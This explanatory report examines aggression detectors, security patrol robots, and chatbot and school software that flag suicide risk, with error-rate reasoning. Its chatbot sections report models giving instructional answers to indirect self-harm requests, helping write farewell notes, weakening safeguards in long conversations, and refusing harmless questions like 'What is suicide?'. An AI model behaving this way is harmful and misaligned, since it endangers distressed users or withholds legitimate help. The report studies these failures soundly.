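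The Valley Hospital in New Jersey tested an aggression detector in a three-year pilot that cost $22,000. Patients with loud voices and cafeteria workers slamming cash registers kept setting off the detector, so the hospital made it less sensitive. It then failed to respond to a man who was screaming and pounding on a desk, and the situation escalated until six security officers came. Daniel Coss, the security chief, told ProPublica that he was phasing out the detector, though he thought the technology could work in another setting.

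### The company's reply

Derek van der Vorst, Sound Intelligence's chief executive, attributed some of the missed screams to "clipping", the distortion that occurs when a sound is too loud for a microphone. Clipping had spoiled some of the recordings, but when ProPublica retested students in a larger space, many screams again failed to trigger an alarm. The company also suggested that the device does not process the highest frequencies, and that shrieks may resemble the crying babies in its training data, which it had labelled as non-aggressive. These explanations are plausible, and they give reason to expect the same misses in a real school.

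Van der Vorst accepted that the system would sometimes misread innocent behaviour and said he worried more about missing violence. But on the students' screams, the detector's misses were at least as bad as its false alarms. His better argument is that ProPublica tested the version of his product that sold less. Cameras from Axis Communications, a Swedish company, made up 90% of the detector's sales, and he said they ran newer and more sophisticated software. Louroe replied that its devices received regular updates.

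Some customers were satisfied. A hospital in Fort Myers, Florida, said the software had detected aggressive behaviour before staff could push a panic button. The security director of Rock Hill Schools in South Carolina said it had detected aggression, although students loudly wishing their friends a happy birthday had also set it off. Neither customer said how many of the alarms were useful.

ProPublica's experts also doubted that the microphones could predict violence, as schools hoped. Some said mass shooters tend to be quiet beforehand. A Louroe representative had told a reporter that the microphone could prevent the next school shooting, but a spokesman later said it was not designed to detect quiet killers.

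### The street trial in Groningen

Sound Intelligence's main early evidence came from the Dutch city of Groningen. According to ProPublica, a 2007 study co-written by a company researcher described microphones at 11 places in the inner city, including a pub district, and compared the detector's findings with police reports of aggressive behaviour. The study called the results "so impressive" and reported that several Dutch police departments, the Dutch railway company and two prisons considered the device "indispensable".

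Police reports at least record what people did, but they leave out fights that nobody reported, so a study that relies on them doesn't count the unreported fights the detector missed. If an alert sent officers to the scene, it also helped create the report that confirmed it. Results from a pub street at night don't carry over to a school cafeteria, where a much smaller share of the shouting leads to violence. The customers' enthusiasm is weak evidence because people who respond to alarms rarely learn what the device missed.

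*Sounds like trouble* (van Hengel, Huisman and Appel, 2009), a later paper from the same circle, makes a more persuasive case for the technology by presenting the detector as an aid for people who watch surveillance cameras. Each operator handled about 80 cameras on average, and an evaluation in one London borough found that operators detected only about 30% of the incidents that happened in view of a camera. A microphone could direct them to the right screen. Even a crude detector could be worth having in a control room, where a false alarm takes up a few seconds of attention, whereas a false alarm in a school can send a security officer to a table of laughing teenagers.

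### Whether newer software would do better

Researchers in speech emotion recognition often report accuracies above 90%. *Beyond Accuracy* (Baah-Mensah and Owusu, 2026) shows why those figures are misleading. The standard collections contain recordings of a few actors, each performing every emotion. If the same actors appear in the training and test recordings, a model can learn how those actors sound when angry without learning how anger sounds in other people.

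Baah-Mensah and Owusu took seven models from five papers and trained each one twice on each of three speech collections, first with the same speakers in training and testing and then with different ones. Accuracy was lower with different speakers every time, by between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points. One model fell from 88% to 25% on a collection with four speakers, where guessing would give 14%. Part of that drop must come from having so few voices to learn from, but another model lost 31 points on a collection with 107 speakers. A microphone in a school corridor mostly picks up people who were not in the training data, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

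The newer approach held up better. One of the seven models uses wav2vec 2.0, a network that learned general features of speech from unlabelled recordings before being trained on emotions. It still scored 90% on new speakers in a German collection and 71% in an English one.

Accuracy drops further when the recordings come from a different collection. *SETEAB* (2026) compares four models across 12 pairings, training each on one collection and testing it on another. The best averaged 37.53%. Collections differ in their speakers, scripts, microphones and labels, so this result doesn't show which difference lowers accuracy most. The *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), which contains 41.6 hours of speech from 200 professional actors, isolates the recording conditions by reserving its Zoom recordings for testing. Sound Intelligence's device also has to work across a change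 of place and language, since the company calibrated it partly on recordings from European customers and Louroe sells it to American schools.

Tests on natural speech are often less natural than their names suggest. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) includes a test called "acted to natural", whose natural speech is improvised dialogue from a collection of performances. *AudioFM* (2026), which presents a general model for sound, tests emotion on three acted collections, one of which has only two actresses. *VoxEmo* (2026) does include television and podcast speech, but its labels for these are listeners' opinions. In El-Tawil and colleagues' monologues, listeners' opinions barely matched speakers' own ratings of their agitation.

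None of these collections uses real assaults as its ground truth, and no independent test of a commercial detector appears to have done so either. A hospital could run such a test fairly cheaply by logging the detector's alerts for a year without showing them to anyone, then comparing the log with the staff's record of assaults. Hiding the alerts would keep the guards' responses to them from distorting that record.

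### What is on sale now

In 2019, ProPublica reported that hundreds of sites around the world, over 100 of them American, used Sound Intelligence's detector. They included prisons, schools, shops, banks and health care facilities. This appears to be the latest public count of the company's customers.

Scream detection has since become a standard feature of some cameras. Axis Communications' *Audio analytics for security and safety* (2025) describes software, included free with the company's compatible cameras, for detecting screams, shouts, speech and breaking glass. The company's datasheet, *AXIS Audio Analytics* (2025), also lists coughing fits and gives a range of 10 metres. Neither document gives an accuracy figure or mentions Sound Intelligence.

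Axis Communications describes its audio analytics in terms closer to event detection than to inferring aggression. Its *Solution overview* defines a shout as a loud voice, often "in anger or to attract attention", which leaves open why the person is shouting. An older version of the datasheet *AXIS Q9307-LV Dome Camera* advertises "stressed voice" analytics, which the newer version calls "screaming voice" analytics.

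Axis warns that rain, thunder, sirens, music or busy scenes with people talking can cause false alerts, and it recommends quiet places such as banks, reception desks and shops after closing time. A school cafeteria at lunch, by contrast, is loud and crowded. By default, an operator who gets an alert can watch the video but can't hear the sound. This makes the operator's check more independent than that of a guard who hears the same shout, because the video can show whether students are fighting or gathered around a birthday cake. The video doesn't help if the person screaming is out of the camera's view.

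Flock Safety, an American company best known for cameras that read number plates, planned to have its outdoor gunshot detectors listen for "human distress" as well. *Flock’s Gunshot Detection Microphones Will Start Listening for Human Voices* (Guariglia, 2025) criticised the plan. Guariglia works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that campaigned against the feature. In July, *Victory! Flock Ends Rollout of Audio “Distress Detection” of Human Voices* (Guariglia, 2026) reported that Flock had announced it would end the pilot.

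## Security robots

Unlike a ceiling microphone, which can only send an alert, a patrol robot can also drive up to the person and speak. The best-known one is the K5, a wheeled robot that the Californian company Knightscope leases to shopping centres, campuses and police forces. It is about 1.6 metres tall, weighs 180 kg and travels at walking pace, according to the New York City Department of Investigation (*DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report*, 2024). It has four high-definition cameras, an infrared camera, 16 microphones and a loudspeaker. It follows a set route and recharges itself.

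### What the K5 detects

Knightscope's current product description, *The Autonomous Security Force*, lists people, devices and number plates as things the K5 robot detects. The company's K5 brochure adds heat detection and alerts about a "person of interest", somebody the customer wants to find. Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Knightscope K5 robot* describes alerts about people in restricted areas, and thermal cameras that detect fires and recently driven cars. The robot also has a call button that connects the user to a person.

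None of these functions needs an emotional signal, and Knightscope's product page doesn't claim that the robot reads emotions. Press accounts are vaguer, which makes them easier to read as claiming that it does. Fortune (2017) wrote that the K5's algorithms look for anomalies that might indicate a crime. Guariglia (2021), in *Police Robots Are Not a Selfie Opportunity*, called such a machine a "robot snitch" that makes decisions about people. MuckRock's *Is the new officer policing your local beat actually a robot?* reported in 2019, from public records, that the robot in Huntington Park, California, could "analyze" its footage for bystanders and potential criminals.

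According to *What the Watchbot Sees*, which summarises another reporter's findings from public records, the Huntington Park robot compared passing faces and number plates with police databases and alerted the police to matches. "Potential criminals" therefore probably meant people already in those databases. Face matching makes errors too, but it is meant to identify people, not to infer what they feel or intend.

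The same model did much less in New York. The NYPD's policy for the robot, *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2023), rules out facial recognition and video analytics, apart from sensors that help the robot avoid obstacles. The robot's thermal sensors alerted officers to dangerously high temperatures. So a passer-by who recognizes a K5 still knows little about what that robot is doing.

Adding emotion recognition might take only new software, since the robots already have cameras and microphones. The K5's brochure lists "workplace violence protection" among its benefits, but for now, with the functions described above, that protection has to come from deterrence, someone pressing the button, or a person watching the video.

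### Where a person comes in

Knightscope describes seven levels of response, and the first three need no human. Sensors detect something, software sorts the alerts and closes the routine ones, and robots move closer and play automated voice warnings. At the fourth level, an analyst in a remote control room checks the alerts the software passes on and can talk to the person through the robot. A supervisor then decides whether to escalate further. The last two levels are a guard on site, who may be armed, and the police.

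The company says its software closes the 90% of alerts that don't matter. In the station example, the detector flagged 9 real threats and about 5,000 harmless people. If the software closed 90% of those alerts and kept all 9 threats, about 500 alerts would remain, and 1.8% of them would be real. That share would be ten times higher than before but still below the 5% needed to justify even a friendly check.

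The software will presumably also close alerts about some real incidents, and Knightscope gives no figure for how many. Staff would rarely notice, because nobody has to look at a closed alert. Knightscope says it logs every automated decision, so a customer could have someone review a random sample of closed alerts each week.

The order of the levels also matters. The robot can warn a person before any human has checked whether the warning makes sense.

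### An emergency button in Huntington Park

In 2019 a fight broke out in the car park of Salt Lake Park in Huntington Park, where a K5 robot marked "POLICE" was on patrol. Gizmodo's *Useless Police Robot Fails to Call For Help When Needed*, which retells an NBC News report, says a woman named Cogo Guebara pressed the robot's emergency button several times. The robot played a message asking her to step aside and continued on its route, occasionally reminding people to keep the park clean. Someone else called the emergency number. Fifteen minutes later, ambulance staff wheeled out a woman with a bleeding cut on her head.

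The robot's call button wasn't connected to the police department. Calls went to Knightscope, and the police couldn't watch the robot's live video. The records behind *What the Watchbot Sees* describe alerts that reach the police and remote users who watch in real time, so the system described in the records did more than the one in the park that day. The city was paying between $60,000 and $80,000 a year for it, depending on the account.

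A witness had seen the fight, decided that it was an emergency and deliberately signalled it, much as TfL suggested its staff could do by raising their arms. Software therefore had nothing to infer. The measurement, inference and forecast were as good as they could be, but nobody had arranged for a response. Even a robot that could recognise fear perfectly would have sent its alert to the same place.

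The button didn't work, and it may also have done harm. Someone who presses it and believes help is coming has less reason to phone for help than she would in a park with no robot.

### The collision at Stanford Shopping Center

In July 2016 a K5 and a 16-month-old boy collided at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. The family told reporters that the robot had knocked him down and run over him (Crowe, 2016, *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*). His right foot swelled but was not broken. His mother said a security guard told her the same robot had hurt another child days earlier (Fortune, 2016).

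Knightscope apologised but gave a different account. According to KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, the company said footage from the robot's cameras showed the boy running towards it. In its account, the robot veered away and stopped, and the boy looked back at his parents, then ran into it and fell. The shopping centre took its robots off patrol.

The two accounts contradict each other about who hit whom. But even in Knightscope's version, a small child whom nobody suspected of anything was hurt because a heavy machine was moving through a crowd. The following year, another K5 in Washington, D.C., failed to detect some steps and drove into a fountain. Unlike a fixed camera, a patrolling robot puts everyone on its route at some small risk of injury, even when there is no incident. An operator should add that risk to the harm of wrongful interventions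 when deciding whether to use one.

### How the New York trial ended

New York's police began a trial of the K5 in the Times Square subway station on 22 September 2023. The robot patrolled from midnight to 6 a.m. Mayor Eric Adams called it a good investment at about $9 an hour, but two officers had to accompany it at all times. Sommerfeldt, in *NYPD ‘robocop’ no longer patrolling following end of pilot program*, reports that Adams suggested the officers were there to stop people vandalising it. ABC7 New York's *NYPD security robot that patrolled Times Square subway station is no longer in use* (2024) reports that the robot never left the mezzanine because it couldn't use stairs.

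Accounts differ on when the trial ended. Sommerfeldt, in the New York Daily News, says the patrols stopped in early December and the robot then sat in storage while the city kept paying for it. The Department of Investigation, which oversees city agencies, says the trial ended in February 2024.

When the department asked the police what the trial had achieved, the only record it received was a deployment plan dated two weeks after the patrols began. The police said they had no plans to use the robot again. The department also criticised the police policy for stating that the robot had no known safety issues, citing the collision in Palo Alto and the fountain incident.

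404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, published in 2026 with the news site Proof News, found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Most of the cancelled deployments used Knightscope's robots. Dublin, Ohio, ended a two-year trial after less than ten months because its robot had identified no criminal incidents and led to no tickets or arrests. San Antonio's airport dropped its robot after a month, partly because it didn't respond efficiently to door alarms.

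These unfavorable figures come from news coverage and customer replies, and reporters hear more about cancelled contracts than about renewals. Knightscope says it has 434 clients, though some may have only its fixed emergency towers.

Dublin's result is also hard to interpret. The city would have recorded no incidents whether the robot had deterred every offender, missed every offence, or patrolled a park where nothing happened. Salem, Oregon, had the same difficulty after robots from another company, Daxbot, patrolled a car park for three months. Complaints fell sharply after the trial ended, but the police couldn't tell whether the robots had a lasting effect or new traffic-calming measures were responsible. A city could measure a robot's effect by sending it to randomly chosen car parks or on randomly chosen nights, then comparing the number of offences the public reported with and without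 it.

### Police robots in Dubai and Hangzhou

Dubai's police, unlike Knightscope, advertised a robot that reads emotions. It joined the force in May 2017. According to the UAE Government's website, it has an "emotion detector", recognises gestures from up to 1.5 metres away, and can tell whether a person is happy, sad or smiling, then changes its expression and greeting to put the person at ease. The robot was a REEM model from the Spanish company PAL Robotics, and Police Magazine's *Dubai Plans to Field Robot Police Officers by 2030* (2017) describes it as a police kiosk.

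The three categories mix emotions (happiness and sadness) with a facial movement, the smile, which people also make when they are nervous or polite. To check the detector, a tester would need to ask visitors how they felt and compare their answers with its output. Dragut and colleagues did this with a different robot, whose face-reading module was right about a quarter of the time.

This matters little for a kiosk, because an overly cheerful greeting does no harm to someone reporting a lost wallet. The same output would be far riskier if officers used it to decide whom to question. The magazine reports that Dubai planned to have robots performing actual police duties by 2030.

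Hangzhou, China, has taken a more modest approach. Popa (2026), in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, reports that the city put 15 humanoid robots on traffic duty in May 2026. They direct cars and spot violations, while human officers enforce the rules. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) describes a 1.88-metre robot on wheels that detects e-bike riders without helmets and politely warns them. A missing helmet, like a person on a railway track, is well suited to camera detection because anyone can check the picture and the right response doesn't depend on how the rider feels.

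The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that general language models can steer simulated humanoid robots. If a manufacturer put such a model in a patrol robot, the same software could control the robot's movements and estimate the mood of the person in front of it.

### When the robot causes the reaction

People react differently to security robots. Fox News found New York subway riders who thought Knightscope's K5 was "kind of scary". Residents of Huntington Park told NBC News that theirs made them feel safer, although its emergency button didn't reach the police. In 2017 a man attacked a K5 in Knightscope's car park, setting off its alarms, and employees detained him until the police came. In Tempe, Arizona, Adam Pioth regularly visited the Daxbot robots that patrolled a business campus, and his video of one ordering an onlooker to leave the premises became popular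 online. When the robots disappeared, he posted a fond farewell.

These are anecdotes and remarks to reporters, not experiments, so they can't show how common each reaction is. They do show that a person's behaviour near a robot may be a response to the robot. A fixed camera doesn't cause the agitation it records, but a robot that drives up to a man, shines its strobe lights and plays a warning may make him raise his voice, back away or stand still and stare. Software could classify any of these reactions as a sign of hostility or guilt.

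Something like this probably happened in Dragut and colleagues' experiment, where software mistook people's concentration on a small humanoid robot for hostility. That robot was meant to be friendly, and a 180 kg patrol robot in an empty station at three in the morning would probably provoke stronger reactions.

In the station example, a second, independent check raised the chance that a flagged person was a threat from 0.18% to about 3%. Suppose the robot drives over to make that check, and its approach unsettles people so much that the check flags 40% of harmless people instead of 5%. Being flagged again would then raise the chance only to about 0.4%. If an attacker has prepared himself to stay calm, an alarmed reaction could even be evidence that a person is harmless. The 40% is invented, but an operator could measure the real figure by having the robot approach some passers-by at random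 and keep its distance from others, then comparing how often the software flags each group.

A human reviewer doesn't automatically fix this. In Knightscope's scheme, the analyst may first see the person after the robot has moved closer and played a warning. By then, a man who was just waiting for a taxi may be shouting at the robot. The K5 records continuously, so the analyst could judge him on footage from before the approach. Silence isn't a good sign of defiance either, because someone who ignores a spoken warning may be deaf or may not speak the language.

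The ability to approach people is also useful, because a robot can carry a human voice to a part of a car park where no guard is standing. "Are you all right?" is a much better opening than an order to leave. Sheila Sparks, whose family runs a guard company in Ohio, told 404 Media that calming a tense situation takes a human touch that a robot can't provide. She has a commercial interest in saying so, but even if she is right, a robot doesn't need to calm people down if it quickly connects them to somebody who can. That requires a working call button and a person at the other end who can send help.

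## Software that reads messages for suicide risk

People sometimes tell a chatbot outright that they are thinking of suicide, which a camera or patrol robot would have to guess. Written messages are therefore a more promising signal of distress than faces or voices. However, McHugh and colleagues found that most people who die by suicide have not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed.

OpenAI's ChatGPT probably has the largest system for checking messages for suicide risk. Many American schools also use software that scans what students write. EU rules on emotion recognition don't cover either system when it analyses only text, because written words are not biometric data.

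### From a chat to a friend's phone

In May 2026 OpenAI began to offer Trusted Contact, an optional feature that can alert a friend or relative when a user seems to be at risk of suicide. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), it works like this:

1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. Software monitors the user's conversations for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
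3. If the software flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
4. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message.

The message gives only the general reason, without details of the chat, and asks the contact to check in. The sample message on OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* also tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe and that the system may have misread the conversation. OpenAI stresses that the feature is not an emergency service. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, but might refer threats against other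 people.

This is a friendly check by someone the user has chosen. Unlike the passer-by in the station, the user decides in advance whether to accept the risk of a false alarm, and can remove the contact at any time. The check can still do harm, because a frightened relative may overreact, and a user who regrets the alert may stop confiding in anyone.

The user gets the warning before any human has checked whether it makes sense, as with the patrol robot's automated warnings. OpenAI promises that no conversation goes to its reviewers for this purpose unless the user has seen the warning. Warning the user first is fairer than secret monitoring, and it gives the user a chance to call the friend, which may well be better than the friend getting an email from a company. But a user who doesn't want the friend to know can stop writing about suicide. OpenAI gives no figures on what people do after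 the warning.

The reviewers' verdict is the closest thing to ground truth in this process, but it is a label assigned by observers. If the friend calls and learns that the user was drafting a scene for a novel, the steps OpenAI describes include no way to record that the alarm was false.

### How many flags would be real

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, put the number of people in the first group at roughly 1.2 million a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users.

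Suppose a detector catches 90% of those 1.2 million people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 1.08 million people who are at risk and about 8 million who are not, so about 12% of its flags are real. Both error rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on the second:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | At-risk users flagged | Other users flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
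| 1% | 1.08 million | 7.99 million | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1.08 million | 0.80 million | 57% |
| 0.01% | 1.08 million | 0.08 million | 93% |

OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off in a footnote, saying it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall (another word for sensitivity).

OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% probably came from a more precise method than the detector in the first row, since a method that wrongly flagged 1% of users could not have produced so low a total without a later correction. But software still helped to make the estimate, so it presumably includes some novelists writing about suicide and leaves out people who only hinted at suicidal thoughts.

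A 12% chance that someone is at real risk is enough to justify showing them a helpline number, because a person who doesn't need it loses only a few seconds. At 12%, alerting a relative is justified only if a needed alert does more than about seven times as much good as a needless one does harm. The reviewers' job is to screen out false alarms, so that the chance of real risk is higher than 12% before anyone contacts a relative.

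A small team could not review nine million flags a week, which is about 54,000 an hour. Only users who have a Trusted Contact go through this process, but if one user in a hundred had one, and they were flagged as often as everyone else, the team would still face about 540 conversations an hour. OpenAI must therefore have few enrolled users, a much stricter threshold for review than the one in this example, or both, and a stricter threshold misses more people.

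A crisis detector with high published precision can still be wrong about most of its flags when crises are rare. *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* reports 98% precision and 83% sensitivity for a health chatbot's crisis detector, but 104 of the 178 test messages were crises. The detector wrongly flagged 2 of the other 74, or 2.7%. With the same error rates and OpenAI's base rate of 0.15%, about 4% of its flags would be correct.

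### Warning signs spread over many messages

A classifier that reads one message at a time misses risk that builds up slowly. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so that ChatGPT might point to a hotline early on and give an unsafe answer many messages later. It also said that its classifier sometimes failed to block content because it underestimated the severity.

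Two months later the company reported that its newest model behaved as intended more than 95% of the time on a set of difficult long conversations. That result did not cover someone who expresses despair on Monday and asks an ordinary-looking question in a new chat on Thursday.

In May 2026 OpenAI described safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier warning signs, written by a model trained for the task. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. They are meant to help it decide whether to refuse a request, calm the conversation down or suggest help.

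OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations. In tests across several conversations, the improvement was 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

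The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in over 4,000 evaluations. Accuracy matters because a mistaken summary can make ChatGPT treat someone as suicidal in later conversations, whereas misreading a single message normally affects only one. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries, which suggests that the summaries rarely disrupt ordinary conversations.

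Even good notes may miss some of the harm. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that people can get worse over days or weeks, for example because they lose sleep and withdraw from others, even if the chatbot never writes anything overtly unsafe. Most safety tests score only the last reply in a short script, so they would not detect this decline.

### A good reply is not the same as good detection

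Most of OpenAI's figures, and most published tests, measure the chatbot's replies rather than how well it detects risk. For instance, the 71 to 77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians was about replies, not about whether a user was in danger. That figure is also not corrected for chance, and two clinicians choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time.

An updated version of GPT-5 scored 91% on OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the score doesn't measure how often the system fails in ordinary use. It also doesn't show how many suicidal users the system overlooks.

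A chatbot can detect a crisis and still reply badly. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 2,046 messages from public mental-health datasets. The models sometimes gave neutral or even instructional answers to indirect requests for dangerous information, although models could label the same messages as signs of a crisis. A judging model rated 0.26% of replies from OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano as harmful, the lowest share, and 2.79% of those from xAI's Grok 4 Fast, the highest. For messages about self-harm, Grok's share was 17.5%.

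A chatbot can respond to suicide risk that a separate detector misses. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared the mental-health chatbot Ash with a detector running alongside it on 20,000 real conversations. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. They used a language model to pick out 800 conversations that might involve suicide or self-injury. The detector had flagged 456 of these. Clinicians read nearly all the others and confirmed 80 real cases that the detector had missed. In 77 of the 80, the chatbot had given the user crisis resources.

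This is probably the best public evidence on detection in real use. The detector's sensitivity among these conversations was at most 85% (456 of 536), even if all 456 catches were real. It may be lower, because nobody checked the catches and the language model may have missed cases too. One user had told Ash about a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency. When the user later wrote only in that code, the detector did not respond, but the chatbot recognised the code and offered help.

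Slingshot's detector uses a fast model to flag anything that might be relevant, then a slower language model to check each flag and remove false alarms. Neither model has access to the chatbot's replies, so the detector and the chatbot are somewhat independent checks on the same words. Slingshot has an obvious interest in the result, though it did report the detector's failures.

### Whether experts agree on who is in crisis

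In *Between Help and Harm*, four experts labeled 206 messages as one of six kinds of crisis or as no crisis. Their agreement was 0.55 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most of the disagreement was about severe anxiety. When one expert saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. They rarely disagreed this way about suicidal messages, which is encouraging for a system that looks only for those.

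Agreement between GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and the experts was 0.65, slightly higher than agreement among the experts. This doesn't show that the model detects crises better than the experts, because the labels again came from observers.

Bentley and colleagues, who mostly work for the mental-health company Spring Health, tested a scoring guide that separates detection from reply. It covers whether the chatbot noticed a sign of risk, asked about it, guided the person to human help, was supportive and kept within its limits. Six clinicians used the guide on 90 conversations between two computer programs, with three rating each one, and their agreement was 0.77 on a similar scale. A clear guide seems to help clinicians agree, although the conversations were simulated and the clinicians had mixed views on how realistic they were.

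The guide rates a missed sign of risk as having high potential for harm, but a false alarm as merely "suboptimal." That weighting is sensible if the system responds with a question or a phone number, but it would be wrong for a system that sends the police.

### What outside tests have found

The clearest independent test of a crisis alert is reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT that gives medical guidance, is supposed to show users who may be suicidal a "Help is available" banner with a link to the US crisis line 988. The researchers wrote 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts and tried each one 16 times with small variations. The banner never appeared for ten of the 14.

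The banner also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought about how to act than for patients who had, although clinicians consider having a specific method a sign of greater danger. For one 27-year-old, the banner appeared all 16 times when the description contained only his symptoms, and never when it also included normal blood-test results. Blood tests don't help determine whether someone is suicidal. ChatGPT Health advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in both versions, so a test that scored only the advice would have found no difference.

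The patients were invented, the test covers one moment in early 2026, and the researchers made the chatbot choose one of four levels of urgency, which people at home don't ask it to do. OpenAI may have fixed the banner since, but a safeguard that disappears when someone adds irrelevant good news is hard to rely on.

Older tests gave worse results. In 2025 Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski sent prompts of increasing suicidal risk to 29 chatbots. None responded adequately by their original criteria, and 48% were inadequate even by relaxed criteria, often because they could not provide correct emergency contacts. A 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, found that chatbots mostly matched clinicians when the risk was very low or very high but failed at intermediate levels. In one study it covered, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran it assessed,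 which would give a detector 100% sensitivity and a 100% false-alarm rate.

Newer models are better at the obvious cases. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said that models "aren't great at detecting that." This failure of detection would be hard to find with a test in which the user states the problem in the first line.

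Teenagers are especially likely to hint, joke or reveal things gradually. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) found that research on real-time detection in chatbots people use is "virtually nonexistent." It cites one study in which chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time to messages that only implied suicidal thoughts. It also describes chatbots refusing to answer harmless questions such as "What is suicide?" Zuromski and colleagues work for Crisis Text Line, which offers human support by text message, so they may be inclined to doubt chatbots. But their main point is that nobody has followed users to see what happened to them, and this is true of the tests above.

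### Whether the help reaches anyone

Zuromski and colleagues describe interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported calling a crisis line, although the chatbots had suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing. Interviews like these can't show how common this is, but a referral to a crisis line is only useful if people call, so the number of referrals is a poor measure of help.

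Trusted Contact tries to do better by bringing in a person, but few people may know it exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), a producer who had never used ChatGPT set up an account and saw no mention of Trusted Contact. When she asked about it, the chatbot suggested she might be thinking of another app, and it acknowledged the feature only after a colleague corrected it. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen it advertised either.

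The first answer was less absurd than it sounds, because the producer was talking to ChatGPT by voice, where the feature didn't yet work. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT may suggest setting up a contact when a user who is typing seems suicidal. It also reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers, so nobody outside the company can tell what share of users the feature covers.

Timing is also a problem, because the contact has to accept before any alert can go out. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before an emergency. People in peer support groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside had asked for a similar way to choose a person in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that suicidal people often believe they are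 a burden on others. Those who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be the least likely to nominate a friend.

### Gaggle and other school software

Students don't choose who receives an alert about them, and often can't opt out of the monitoring. O'Daffer (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor students for schools. Ten advertised flagging by AI, but only six described a team of people who review the flags. Twelve monitored students around the clock. Two offered a crisis response by their own staff, who could contact the police at their discretion.

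*The free school laptop comes home with a spy inside* (Komando, 2026) reports that Gaggle, one of the best-known products, scans essays, emails and chats in about 1,500 school districts. Human moderators read what the software flags before alerting the school. The Associated Press obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them not concerning, and more than 200 of these false alarms came from homework.

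So officials saw something real in over a third of the alerts, far more than the 12% in the ChatGPT example. This is partly because Gaggle also looks for violence, drugs and other trouble, so a school can find an alert worthwhile even when nobody's life is at risk. The count also leaves out students in danger whom the software missed.

The Associated Press found that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some of these may have saved a child's life and others may have been frightening and unnecessary, but the count doesn't distinguish between them. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl was arrested over an offensive joke that the software had flagged in a chat. Her mother said officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. The software had accurately detected what she wrote, and the harm came from how adults responded.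 Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment.

Critics of the software describe other harms. Jackson (2026), in *Your Kids Are Being Watched*, writes that alerts from GoGuardian, a rival product, reached school police in Baltimore on nights and weekends, and that the software flagged Bible verses for containing the word "naked." He also says that 29 to 30% of LGBTQ students in monitored schools reported being outed by such software. The survey question seems to have included students who knew someone else this had happened to, so the share who were outed themselves is probably smaller.

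School officials and the companies say that alerts have saved lives. They may be right, since a counsellor who reaches a suicidal student in time can make a great difference, but a student who is alive after an alert might have survived without it. Jackson cites a 2023 RAND study that found only scant evidence that these tools prevent youth suicide, and concludes that schools' main reason for buying them "falls apart." That goes too far, because scant evidence that the tools work doesn't show that they fail. Districts could test the software by introducing it in randomly chosen schools first and comparing hospital visits for self-harm, although suicides are too rare for any single district to measure the effect on deaths.

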